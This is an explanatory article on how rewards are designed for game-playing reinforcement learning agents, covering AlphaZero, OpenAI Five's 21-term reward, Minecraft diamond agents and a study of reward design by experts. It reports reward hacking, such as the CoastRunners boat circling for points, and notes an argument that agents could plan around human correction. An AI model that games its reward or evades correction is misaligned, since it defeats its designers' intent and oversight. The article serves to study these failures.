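# Hand-written rewards and human demonstrations in training game-playing AI

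## How a game-playing agent is trained, and where its reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to choose the actions. Researchers have tested it mainly on games. In 2016 a program trained partly in this way beat one of the world's best Go players, and by 2018 the strongest algorithms outscored people on about 70% of the Atari console games that researchers use as a test set.

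All of these programs needed a rule that turns events in the game into rewards. The learning algorithm does not include one, so somebody has to choose or write it. For Go the rule is short: a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. For many other behaviours that people might want from a game-playing program, it is much less obvious what to write. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, worked on an alternative in which a person demonstrates the behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward from the recording. To judge whether this is better than writing the rule by hand, we need to know what a reward does during training.

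### States, actions and returns

The learner is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. In a video game, the environment is the game program. At each step of play, the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, and picks an action, such as pressing the left key. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, which usually assigns a probability to each available action instead of naming just one. A complete game is called an episode.

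The standard mathematical model of a game-playing agent's task is the Markov decision process. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward function takes the state the agent was in, its action and the state that followed, and returns a single number. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include any information from the past that affects what happens next. A single screenshot does not show which way a ball is moving, so Atari agents normally receive the last four frames stacked together, which at the usual 84 by 84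 pixels comes to 28,224 numbers.

What training tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 all rewards count almost equally. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that the agent effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so the common choice of 0.99 gives a horizon of roughly 100 steps. The weight on rewards falls gradually, and a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its full value.

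Since both the game and the policy may involve chance, the agent is trained to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over many episodes. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a toy driving task in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that arrives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Whoever chooses these returns also decides, perhaps without noticing, that driving is better than staying parked whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six.

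A deep reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy in a loop. The agent plays under its current policy, and the algorithm uses the recorded rewards to estimate which actions led to higher returns than usual. It then adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely, and the agent plays again. Training often takes millions of frames in total.

The environment supplies the reward to the learning algorithm. Gymnasium's *Env*, the reference page for a common programming interface between algorithms and environments, describes a function named step(), which the algorithm calls with an action and which returns the next observation and the reward. The algorithm receives the reward only as a number. If the function gave a reward of zero every time, all policies would have the same return and there would be nothing to learn. If its rewards ranked the wrong behaviour highest,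 the algorithm would train that behaviour in the same way.

The choice of reward is easy to overlook because most people who study reinforcement learning never have to write one. Roy notes that most research uses established benchmarks with ready-made rewards, but that the choice of reward is a major factor in whether a system built for a real application succeeds. The teaching literature also gives reward design little attention. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook on how to design a reward when nobody has supplied a measure of performance.

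### Catcher

In Catcher, a small test game in the PyGame Learning Environment, pieces of fruit fall from the top of the screen and the agent slides a paddle left or right to catch them. The reward is simply +1 for each catch and −1 for each miss. The game ends when the agent runs out of lives. Besides the screen image, the software can supply the state as four numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and velocity, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical position.

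The actions are left and right, and a policy is a rule for pressing those keys given the four numbers or the picture. The return is catches minus misses, with discounting if the designer wants it. With three lives, every finished game contains three misses, so the undiscounted return is the number of catches minus three.

A programmer writes this reward. PyGame Learning Environment's *Wrapping and Adding Games*, which uses Catcher as its worked example, requires anyone adding a game to write a function that returns the score, which they can compute from anything they like, such as the number of lives left. The environment keeps the rewards in a small table that the user can overwrite. The defaults are 1 for a positive event, −1 for a negative one, 0 for each tick of the clock, −5 for losing and 5 for winning. If a version of Catcher gives rewards only for catches and misses, swapping the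 two values will make the same algorithm train a paddle that dodges fruit.

The designer also has a task metric, which measures what the designer wants the agent to achieve and may differ from the reward used in training. Knox and colleagues describe a performance metric as a function that scores whole policies and so ranks them. If the metric in Catcher is fruit caught per game, the plain +1 and −1 rule ranks policies in the same order as the metric, apart from the effects of discounting. The metric and the training reward often differ because designers add terms to the reward to make learning faster, a practice known as reward shaping.

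Designers are tempted to do so when rewards are sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. MiniHack is a family of small dungeon games. According to its *Reward Function* page, the agent by default receives +1 for reaching the staircase down, −0.01 for a move that fails to advance the game clock, such as walking into a wall, and 0 otherwise. An agent that starts by acting at random may wander through many episodes before it first finds the stairs, and until then it has no success to learn from. A dense reward gives frequent feedback. Catcher lies between the two, since the agent receives nothing while a fruit is in the air, but a randomly moving paddle will catch some fruit by luck. A designer could make the reward denser by giving a small reward on every frame in which the paddle gets closer to the point below the fruit.

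That extra reward encourages one way of achieving the designer's aim, which is to catch fruit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a dilemma between two extremes: a reward can be easy to optimise but poorly matched to the designer's intent, or well matched but too sparse to learn from efficiently. A poorly matched reward allows reward hacking, in which the agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. The dilemma is minor in Catcher, which is one reason the game is a good first example but a poor guide to harder games.

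### Playing like a cautious beginner

Suppose someone wants an agent that plays Catcher like a cautious beginner. The paddle would wait until it is fairly clear where the fruit will land, move in short taps, overshoot and come back, and occasionally miss. Most people can picture this style, but it is unclear how to express it in the reward table. None of the table's five entries concerns hesitation, and the four state numbers record where things are and how fast the paddle is moving, not style.

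A designer can try to write a reward that makes an agent catch fruit with a paddle the way a cautious beginner would. Caution suggests slowness, so the designer might subtract a little for paddle speed on every frame. If the penalty is small, the best policy under that rule catches the fruit with as little movement as possible, as a very economical expert would. If the designer then adds a reward for waiting, the best policy holds still until the last frame from which it can still make the catch, and always arrives on time. Because beginners miss, the designer might also reduce the penalty for misses. Each patch adds another number to tune, and training still pushes the agent towards the best possible play under the patched rule, even though much of being a beginner is not playing the best way.

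A suitable reward does exist, and it is easy to state in English: it gives +1 whenever the agent does what the beginner would have done in the same state, and 0 otherwise. (A beginner who sometimes goes left and sometimes right from the same spot would need a subtler rule.) But to turn this into code, the designer has to know what the beginner would do in every state, which is the very policy they were trying to obtain. Muslimani and colleagues make a similar distinction when they discuss the "reward hypothesis", the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some reward. They point out that even if the hypothesis is true, it does not help with the practical difficulty of designing the reward function.

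Researchers can record the behaviour by asking a beginner to play carefully and saving the states and key presses. The main precaution is to stop before the beginner becomes skilled. At 30 frames per second, one of the game library's typical settings, five minutes of play yields 9,000 state-action pairs.

Some evidence suggests that people also agree less about style than about success when they only have to recognise it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a small test in which two of its authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated whether each robot had done its task and whether it had done so in the way they would expect. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. The test had only two raters and used simulated robots rather than the fruit-catching game. Still, if people disagree about which behaviour looks natural, a programmer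 will find it harder to write a formula for "natural" than for "caught the fruit".

### Three claims about demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of someone performing the task, stored as observations with or without the actions taken. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on demonstrations to train a policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can then train a policy on that reward.

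Tucker and colleagues argued for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. "It is often easier to provide demonstrations of a target behavior", they wrote, than to design a reward function that describes it. They added that designing a suitable reward is difficult even for experienced engineers and impossible for end users. They were partly motivated by the fact that, in 2018, algorithms that optimise a known reward were beating people on most Atari games, while no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human level on any.

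Their position contains three claims, which need separate tests:

- Deep reinforcement learning requires a designer to specify the reward.
- Specifying it well is hard.
- Demonstrations of the behaviour are often easier to supply.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. In ordinary Catcher, the designer specified the reward with two numbers, which anyone could type faster than they could record a game. Go's reward is also trivial to write, but no human can demonstrate the behaviour wanted, which is play stronger than any human's. Other behaviours are hard both to write down and to perform, such as steering forty units at once in a battle game with a particular tactical style. A behaviour is not easy to demonstrate just because its reward is hard to write. The whole argument holds in cases like the cautious beginner, and the word "often" is right only if many of the behaviours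 people care about resemble that case.

The choice between a hand-written reward and demonstrations also depends on who supplies them. Muslimani and colleagues observe that in applied projects, the person who knows the task typically lacks the expertise to define a reward and has to explain their preferences and constraints to a practitioner who writes it. Experts who can perform the task, not just describe it, can avoid this step by giving a demonstration. Demonstrations lose this advantage when a practitioner works alone on a game with an obvious score.

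A demonstration that is easy to give may still provide too little data to learn from. Tucker and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning needs millions of frames of experience, and that collecting that many from human players would be slow and prohibitively expensive. At 30 frames per second, one million frames take more than nine hours to record. The claim that demonstrations are easy to give therefore depends on methods that can learn from a handful of recordings. Their experiments on Catcher and the racing game Enduro did not measure human effort, since the demonstrations came from an agent already trained on the true reward.

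There are several alternatives to writing a reward by hand. The simplest is to use the game's own score or win-loss result as the reward. Behavioural cloning trains the agent to imitate demonstrations and uses no reward. Another approach is to have people judge play, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined such judgements with demonstrations to replace the hand-coded reward. The most recent proposal is to have a language model draft reward code from a description of the task, then revise it based on how agents trained on the draft behave.

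## The view that a game's own score or result is reward enough

Most games already come with a scoring rule. An Atari game adds up points, and a game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw. If an agent can become a superb player by training on that score or result alone, nobody has to write a reward by hand or give a demonstration. This is roughly what happened in several famous cases.

### Points, wins and losses

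On Atari, the reward at each step is the change in the game's score, so the same algorithm can train on dozens of games without anyone writing a reward for each. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) point out that agents trained to maximise the score learned to recognise objects, navigate and control their movements, as each game demanded. Researchers did alter the score slightly before using it as a reward. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for games with very different scores. An agent trained this way gets the same reward for a 10-point target as for a 100-point one.

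Go is a purer example. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started from records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself (self-play). Silver, Hubert and colleagues then built a more general version, AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting from random play and knowing only the rules.

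AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a number, v, that predicts the result of the game. Before each move, a search explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network rates as likely and promising, and moves it has not yet tried much. The number of times the search visits each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. The program uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

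l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting results, and the second shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. The third discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly. Everything the program learns about good play comes from z, the game's result.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training in which 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish and lost none. It lost eight of 100 games to Elmo, a champion shogi program, and won 60 of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. It independently discovered the twelve chess openings most popular with human players.

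Stockfish at that time judged positions with a weighted set of features that people had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety. These features made up an evaluation function rather than a reward, but a designer writing a dense reward for chess would probably begin with the same list. AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish without using them. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, however, that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The training method carries over from game to game, but each game needs its own network.

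### Why a game with a winner is the easy case

In Go, chess and shogi, a few lines of code can compute the result of a game from the rules. People also judge players by that result, so the task metric and the training reward are the same. Almost the only choice left to the designer is the value of a draw. AlphaZero scores a draw as 0, halfway between a loss at −1 and a win at +1. If a draw also counted as −1, the same algorithm would train a player that takes risks in level positions, because a draw would be no better than a loss.

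The reward is also extremely sparse, at zero until the last move, but self-play makes it learnable. When two random players finish a game of Go, one of them wins, so even the earliest training games contain successes to learn from. The opponent then improves along with the agent, which keeps the results fairly even. A beginner who played only a champion would lose every game, and the results would not show which moves were better. The MiniHack agent that wanders without finding the staircase has the same problem, and it has no opponent whose level could be lowered.

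A win-or-loss reward cannot specify a manner of play, however, any more than +1 per fruit can produce a cautious beginner in Catcher.

### The argument that reward is enough

Silver, Singh and their co-authors, all at DeepMind, generalised from these successes to the hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They argue that in a rich enough world, even a simple goal is hard to achieve without perception, memory, planning and social skill, so an agent that gets very good at the goal must acquire those abilities. Their main example is Go. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, each with its own objective, and had trouble fitting the parts together. AlphaZero learned all of them by maximising a single reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

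They also argue that the choice of reward may matter less than people assume. Their example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, or even set up a pebble-collecting company. They think imitation offers less, because a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester.

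This is a claim about where ability comes from, whereas the designer's problem is to choose a reward that produces the behaviour they want. The pebble reward might produce an extremely capable agent, but it would collect pebbles, which is no use to someone who wanted something else. Silver, Singh and colleagues accept that a reward chosen for the purpose can in principle encode any behaviour, but they set that point aside as weaker than their own hypothesis. For Tucker and colleagues, choosing that reward was the whole difficulty. Both groups could be right. Silver, Singh and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience learning will take, and they call intermediate feedback essential when the stream of experience is very long.

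Vamplew, Smith and colleagues wrote the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that a board game like Go may have a single clear objective, but they object to assuming that one number can represent several conflicting objectives in less restricted settings. That number is usually a weighted sum, which can rule out the compromise the designer wants.

A weighted sum of scores can rule out a balanced policy, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a racing agent can learn three policies, each scored for speed and for clean driving. A reckless policy scores 10 and 0, a timid one 0 and 10, and a balanced one 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and clean driving has weight 1 − w, the three totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two totals is at least 5, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. Ranking policies by their worse score would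 put it first. A designer could still turn that rule into a single number given at the end of the race, so the example counts more against weighted sums, which designers usually write, than against single-number rewards in general.

Vamplew and colleagues also raise a practical doubt about the reward hypothesis, which is that a suitable reward may exist without anyone being able to write it. An engineer can describe a squirrel as maximising "survival" and still not know how to write a reward that makes an agent behave like a squirrel. They think it will typically be easier to specify several rewards separately than to find one number that captures everything. They also worry about the pebble example, because an agent that pursues one quantity without limit may do great harm along the way.

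In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) restated the case for reward, this time against training on human data and human judgements. When an expert rates an action before seeing what it leads to, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences in the environment. A person who eats a cake and reports on the taste gives a grounded reward, while an expert who judges the recipe in advance does not. A win at Go is also grounded, as is a formal checker's acceptance of a proof. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with such a checker.

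Silver and Sutton write that agents like AlphaZero did not make the leap from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. They propose a neural network that selects and combines signals to suit a user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, with the user's reported satisfaction used to adjust the network over time. This departs from the view that the environment's own score is enough, because a person's judgement again helps decide what the score should be.

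One response, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), describes how reinforcement learning developers deal with bad rewards in practice. They train an agent, see what it does, change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result, and train again. This matters when counting successes, because a published agent with a simple reward may be the last of several attempts, and the reward alone does not show how much human correction went into it. The response argues that this loop will fail once agents can plan around the correction. It also describes how the fitness reward could go wrong, with the agent raising the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker.

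### OpenAI Five and its 21 weights

Dota 2 also has a clear winner, so it is a good test of whether the result is still reward enough in a much longer game. Two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the ancient. Players collect gold and experience that make their characters, called heroes, more powerful. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained by self-play, beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. A typical game lasts 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from each hero, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

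Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give their goal as maximising the probability of winning against professionals. The reward they used in training had 21 weighted terms, of which winning was one:

| Event | Weight | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Enemy ancient's health (as a fraction) | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
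| Unlocking "mega" creeps by destroying the last barracks | 4 | Team |
| Destroying a tower, tiers 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | Hero |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Hero |
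| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Hero |
| Change in own health (as a fraction) | 2 | Hero |
| Change in own mana, the energy for spells (as a fraction) | 0.75 | Hero |
| Last hit: the killing blow on an enemy creep, a minor computer-controlled soldier | −0.16 | Hero |
| Deny: the killing blow on a friendly creep | 0.15 | Hero |
| Being in the wrong lane, per second | −0.15 | Hero |

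The people who wrote these numbers knew the game. In *Dota Reward Function*, an earlier OpenAI description of the reward, dfarhi (2018) writes that the company's "local Dota experts" designed the signals at the start and changed them only a handful of times. Berner and colleagues likewise report that they constructed the reward once, based on team members' familiarity with Dota, and that the initial choice worked fairly well. This case is evidence against the view that hand-written rewards are hopeless for complicated games. However, the team could check its guesses against an undisputed metric, because bad weights would lead to lost games, whereas someone designing an AI to play like a cautious beginner has no such check.

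The strangest entry is the −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy hero, which is normally a good thing to do. A kill brings gold and experience, which the table already rewards. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience, these are worth 300 × 0.006 + 200 × 0.002 = 2.2, and the penalty reduces the total to 1.6. The designers thought the total was too high without this correction. Last hits have a negative weight for the same reason, and their total after the correction is about 0.4. In the 2018 version, the weight for a last hit was +0.16. A single weight is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent should seek or avoid an event, because the terms overlap.

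Health has its own formula, which the team never tuned. A hero with fraction x of full health has a health score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, which training multiplies by the weight of 2. Losing the first half of its health lowers a hero's reward by about 0.56, and losing the second half lowers it by about 1.44, so damage matters more when the hero is already close to dying.

Three adjustments apply to the rewards in the table. First, the average reward of the five enemies is subtracted from each hero's reward, so the rewards of all ten heroes sum to zero. Without this, both copies of the agent could collect reward by gathering gold and leaving each other alone. dfarhi explains that, because of the subtraction, a reward for destroying towers also rewards defending them.

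The next adjustment is for game time. Heroes become so powerful later in the game that most of the raw reward would come from the closing stages, and the opening would have too little influence on training. The designers therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. The factor is 0.6 after ten minutes and about 0.1 after 45.

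A setting called team spirit, τ, controls how much the heroes share their rewards. A hero whose own reward is ρ, on a team with average reward ρ̄, receives (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. At τ = 0 each hero receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Low values make individual skills easier to learn early in training, because each hero's reward then depends mostly on its own actions. In the 2018 version, the designers raised τ from 0.2 to 0.97 during training.

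The designers used the lane penalty to expose the agent to a variety of hero arrangements, not to teach it good play. During training, they assigned heroes to particular parts of the map and penalised them for leaving early. They removed the restriction for evaluation. People also scripted some decisions that the policy never made, including which items to buy and how to control the courier.

### Would winning have been enough?

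Berner and colleagues tested this in a small experiment. They trained one agent with a reward only for the result of the game and compared it with another trained on the full table. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. To the researchers' surprise, the win-only agent reached 155. A hand-scripted bot scored 100, so the agent would beat it almost every time. The win-only agent needed far more experience than the one trained on the full reward, and it seemed weak in the opening, though it had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

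The experiment also had to change the discount factor. The comparison run used γ = 0.9993, at which a win 20,000 steps away counts for less than a millionth of its full value. At the start of such a game, the win has almost no influence, and the other reward terms have to guide play. The win-only run used γ = 0.99996, which leaves the same win with about 45% of its value. However, a longer horizon makes learning noisier, because each action gets credit or blame for everything that happens in the following hour.

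The evidence therefore does not rule out learning Dota from wins alone, but it does not show that the table was unnecessary either. The win-only run was small, and nobody has shown that it would have reached championship level. In their main account, the researchers call the extra signals important for successful training. The table clearly sped up training, and the project still took ten months. The researchers also suspect that the shaped reward influenced how OpenAI Five approached the game. Their reward loosely follows a kind of shaping that, in theory, leaves the best policy unchanged, but they note that this guarantee does not apply to their version.

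### Racing etiquette and Minecraft diamonds

Silver and Sutton include the racing game Gran Turismo in their list of successes from simulators with a clear reward. They are referring to Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that beat some of the world's best players. Its reward was less clear than the list suggests, because a driver who wins by ramming the others off the track has broken the rules of the sport, and those rules leave a lot to the judgement of human stewards. Wurman and colleagues, who described the agent in *Nature* in 2022, called the sportsmanship rules important but under-specified.

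They therefore wrote an approximation. Sophy earned reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost it for leaving the course, hitting walls and letting the tyres slide. Separate penalties covered contact with other cars, including running into the car in front. None of these terms reproduces a steward's verdict, which depends on who was at fault. If the penalty for any contact is large, the agent learns to give way whenever a rival comes close, but if it is small, the agent learns to accept collisions that gain it more reward than they lose. In Dota, the extra terms mostly sped up learning towards a goal that the final result already measured, whereas in racing some of them had to express part of the goal that the finishing order leaves out.

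Minecraft, an open-world building game, has no winner. Researchers have used obtaining a diamond as a challenge because it takes a long chain of steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) reported that their algorithm DreamerV3 was the first to collect diamonds from scratch, without human data or a curriculum (a planned sequence of easier tasks). DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen next and the reward that will follow, and trains its policy on imagined play inside that model.

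"Without human data" is an accurate description of DreamerV3's training, but people still put knowledge of the game into the reward. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copied DreamerV3's set-up to compare another method with it, lists twelve items that each earn the agent +1: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. The list follows the steps for getting a diamond, which whoever wrote it already knew. In that comparison, DreamerV3 averaged a reward of 9.1 after 100 million training steps, so a typical episode got as far as the furnace or slightly beyond.

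Hafner and colleagues call these rewards sparse, and by the standards of Atari they are. But rewarding the milestones along the way helps the agent a lot. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, which gives a horizon of about 333 steps. An experienced human player takes around 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so a reward for the diamond alone would have effectively no value at the start of an episode. An agent acting at random would also almost never find a diamond to learn from. With the milestones, the next reward is usually within reach. Twelve items are still far easier to write down than 21 tuned weights, and DreamerV3 still had to discover for itself how to find iron and survive the night.

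Dreamer 4, a more recent agent from the same line of work, relies on human play as well as rewards. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how it learned the diamond task entirely from recordings, without practising in the game. The researchers defined 20 tasks and used the recordings to train the agent to copy the players' actions and predict the reward for each task. They then improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside a learned model of the game. Half of the training data consisted of sequences in which the player completed one of the tasks. During evaluation, a fixed series of prompts directs the agent from one task to the next until it reaches a diamond. The recordings replaced the trial-and-error exploration that DreamerV3 needed, but people still decided which tasks counted as progress and in what order the agent should attempt them.

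## Why rewards written by hand go wrong

A deep reinforcement learning algorithm optimises whatever number it receives, so it is only useful for tasks that somebody can turn into a number. Some people want an agent to race cleanly, hunt for bugs in a game or play like a particular kind of person. They often have neither a ready-made score, as in Go, nor a reliable way to check a reward they write themselves, as in Dota, so the reward limits what the method can do for them.

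Hand-written rewards face four difficulties. The true goal may be so sparse that an untrained agent never reaches it. A proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure or learn from, may reward behaviour that nobody wanted. A reward tuned by trial and error may work with one learning algorithm and fail with another. Finally, some behaviour has no score at all. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse, as a well-known boat race illustrates.

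### The boat that circled

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI included it in an internal set of racing games for testing algorithms and used the points as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the trained agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. The agent kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

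OpenAI used the game's own score as the reward instead of writing one, so this case is evidence against the view that a game's score is a sufficient reward. The score works for human players because they already know that the point of a race is to finish it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. OpenAI's account is slightly different, because in it the score was the whole reward and there was no separate reward for finishing that the targets could supplement.

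Suppose that in a simplified version of the game, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and a boat that completes the course collects 15 points in all. In the lagoon, a boat can circle every 20 steps and each time hit three one-point targets, which reappear before the next circuit. It can make 50 circuits and earn 150 points. Circling is the best policy under this reward, earning ten times as much as completing the course, so a better learning algorithm would just learn to circle sooner.

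The designer might add a bonus of 200 points for finishing. If the course takes 300 steps, a boat that races straight to the line now earns 215 points. But a boat that first circles for 700 steps collects another 105 and still finishes in time, for a total of 320. The designer could then also subtract 0.2 points per step, which is more than the 0.15 per step that circling earns. Racing straight to the line would then earn 155 points and circling first would earn 120, so the repair works. But it works only if the designer knows how many points per step the lagoon gives. If another corner of the map offered 0.25 points per step, the boat would go there and circle.

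### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

If the designer removes the targets and rewards only crossing the finishing line, the reward matches the goal but is as sparse as MiniHack's reward for finding the stairs. The natural remedy is to add a bonus for progress. If the bonus rewards every metre gained and subtracts nothing for metres lost, the boat can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth. An early agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle had a bonus for progress towards its destination, and it learned to ride in a loop.

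Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first chooses a potential function, Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. In the boat race, Φ could be the fraction of the course that the boat has covered. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is then

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Suppose a boat goes from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, then to one with potential 3, and back to where it began. Its bonuses are +3, −2 and −1, which add up to zero. The same happens on any loop, because the potential of each state on it enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Circling therefore earns no bonus.

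A similar cancellation covers whole episodes and other discount factors. If an episode runs from state s₀ to state s_T in T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because all the terms in between cancel. If the designer sets Φ to zero in every state where an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent's choices have no effect on that amount. All policies gain or lose the same sum from a given start, so the best policy without the bonus is still the best policy with it.

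Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to such bonuses. Wiewiora (2011) explains that, for several standard algorithms, a learner that receives a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials as its estimates of future return, so the potentials are in effect first guesses that the learner corrects with experience.

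The theorem helps with sparse rewards, but it cannot fix a bad proxy, because it preserves the best policy under whatever reward the designer started with. The toy boat still scores 135 points more by circling than by finishing when the designer adds a potential-based progress bonus to its original score. The designer also has to come up with a useful potential. Many practitioners, including OpenAI's Dota team, have used bonuses without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler, direct bonuses, while reports that potential-based bonuses speed up learning have typically come from grid worlds and other small systems.

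### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To test how well this works, the researchers gave 30 people a task small enough for a computer to check their answers exactly.

The task takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and some walls in between. The agent has 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent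 is not hungry and 0 otherwise is correct and easy to write, and all of the available algorithms could learn from it.

The participants came from four American research universities and had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. More than half were doctoral students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings while thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus another $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

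Almost all participants (97%) added shaping that the task did not need. The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted reward and compared it with the best policy under the metric, for all 12 placements of food and water. 83% of the rewards produced the right behaviour when food and water were close together, but only 47% did when they were as far apart as possible. The other 53% failed to encode the task.

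The commonest cause was a misunderstanding of what the numbers do. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and scored them accordingly. One of them wrote:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

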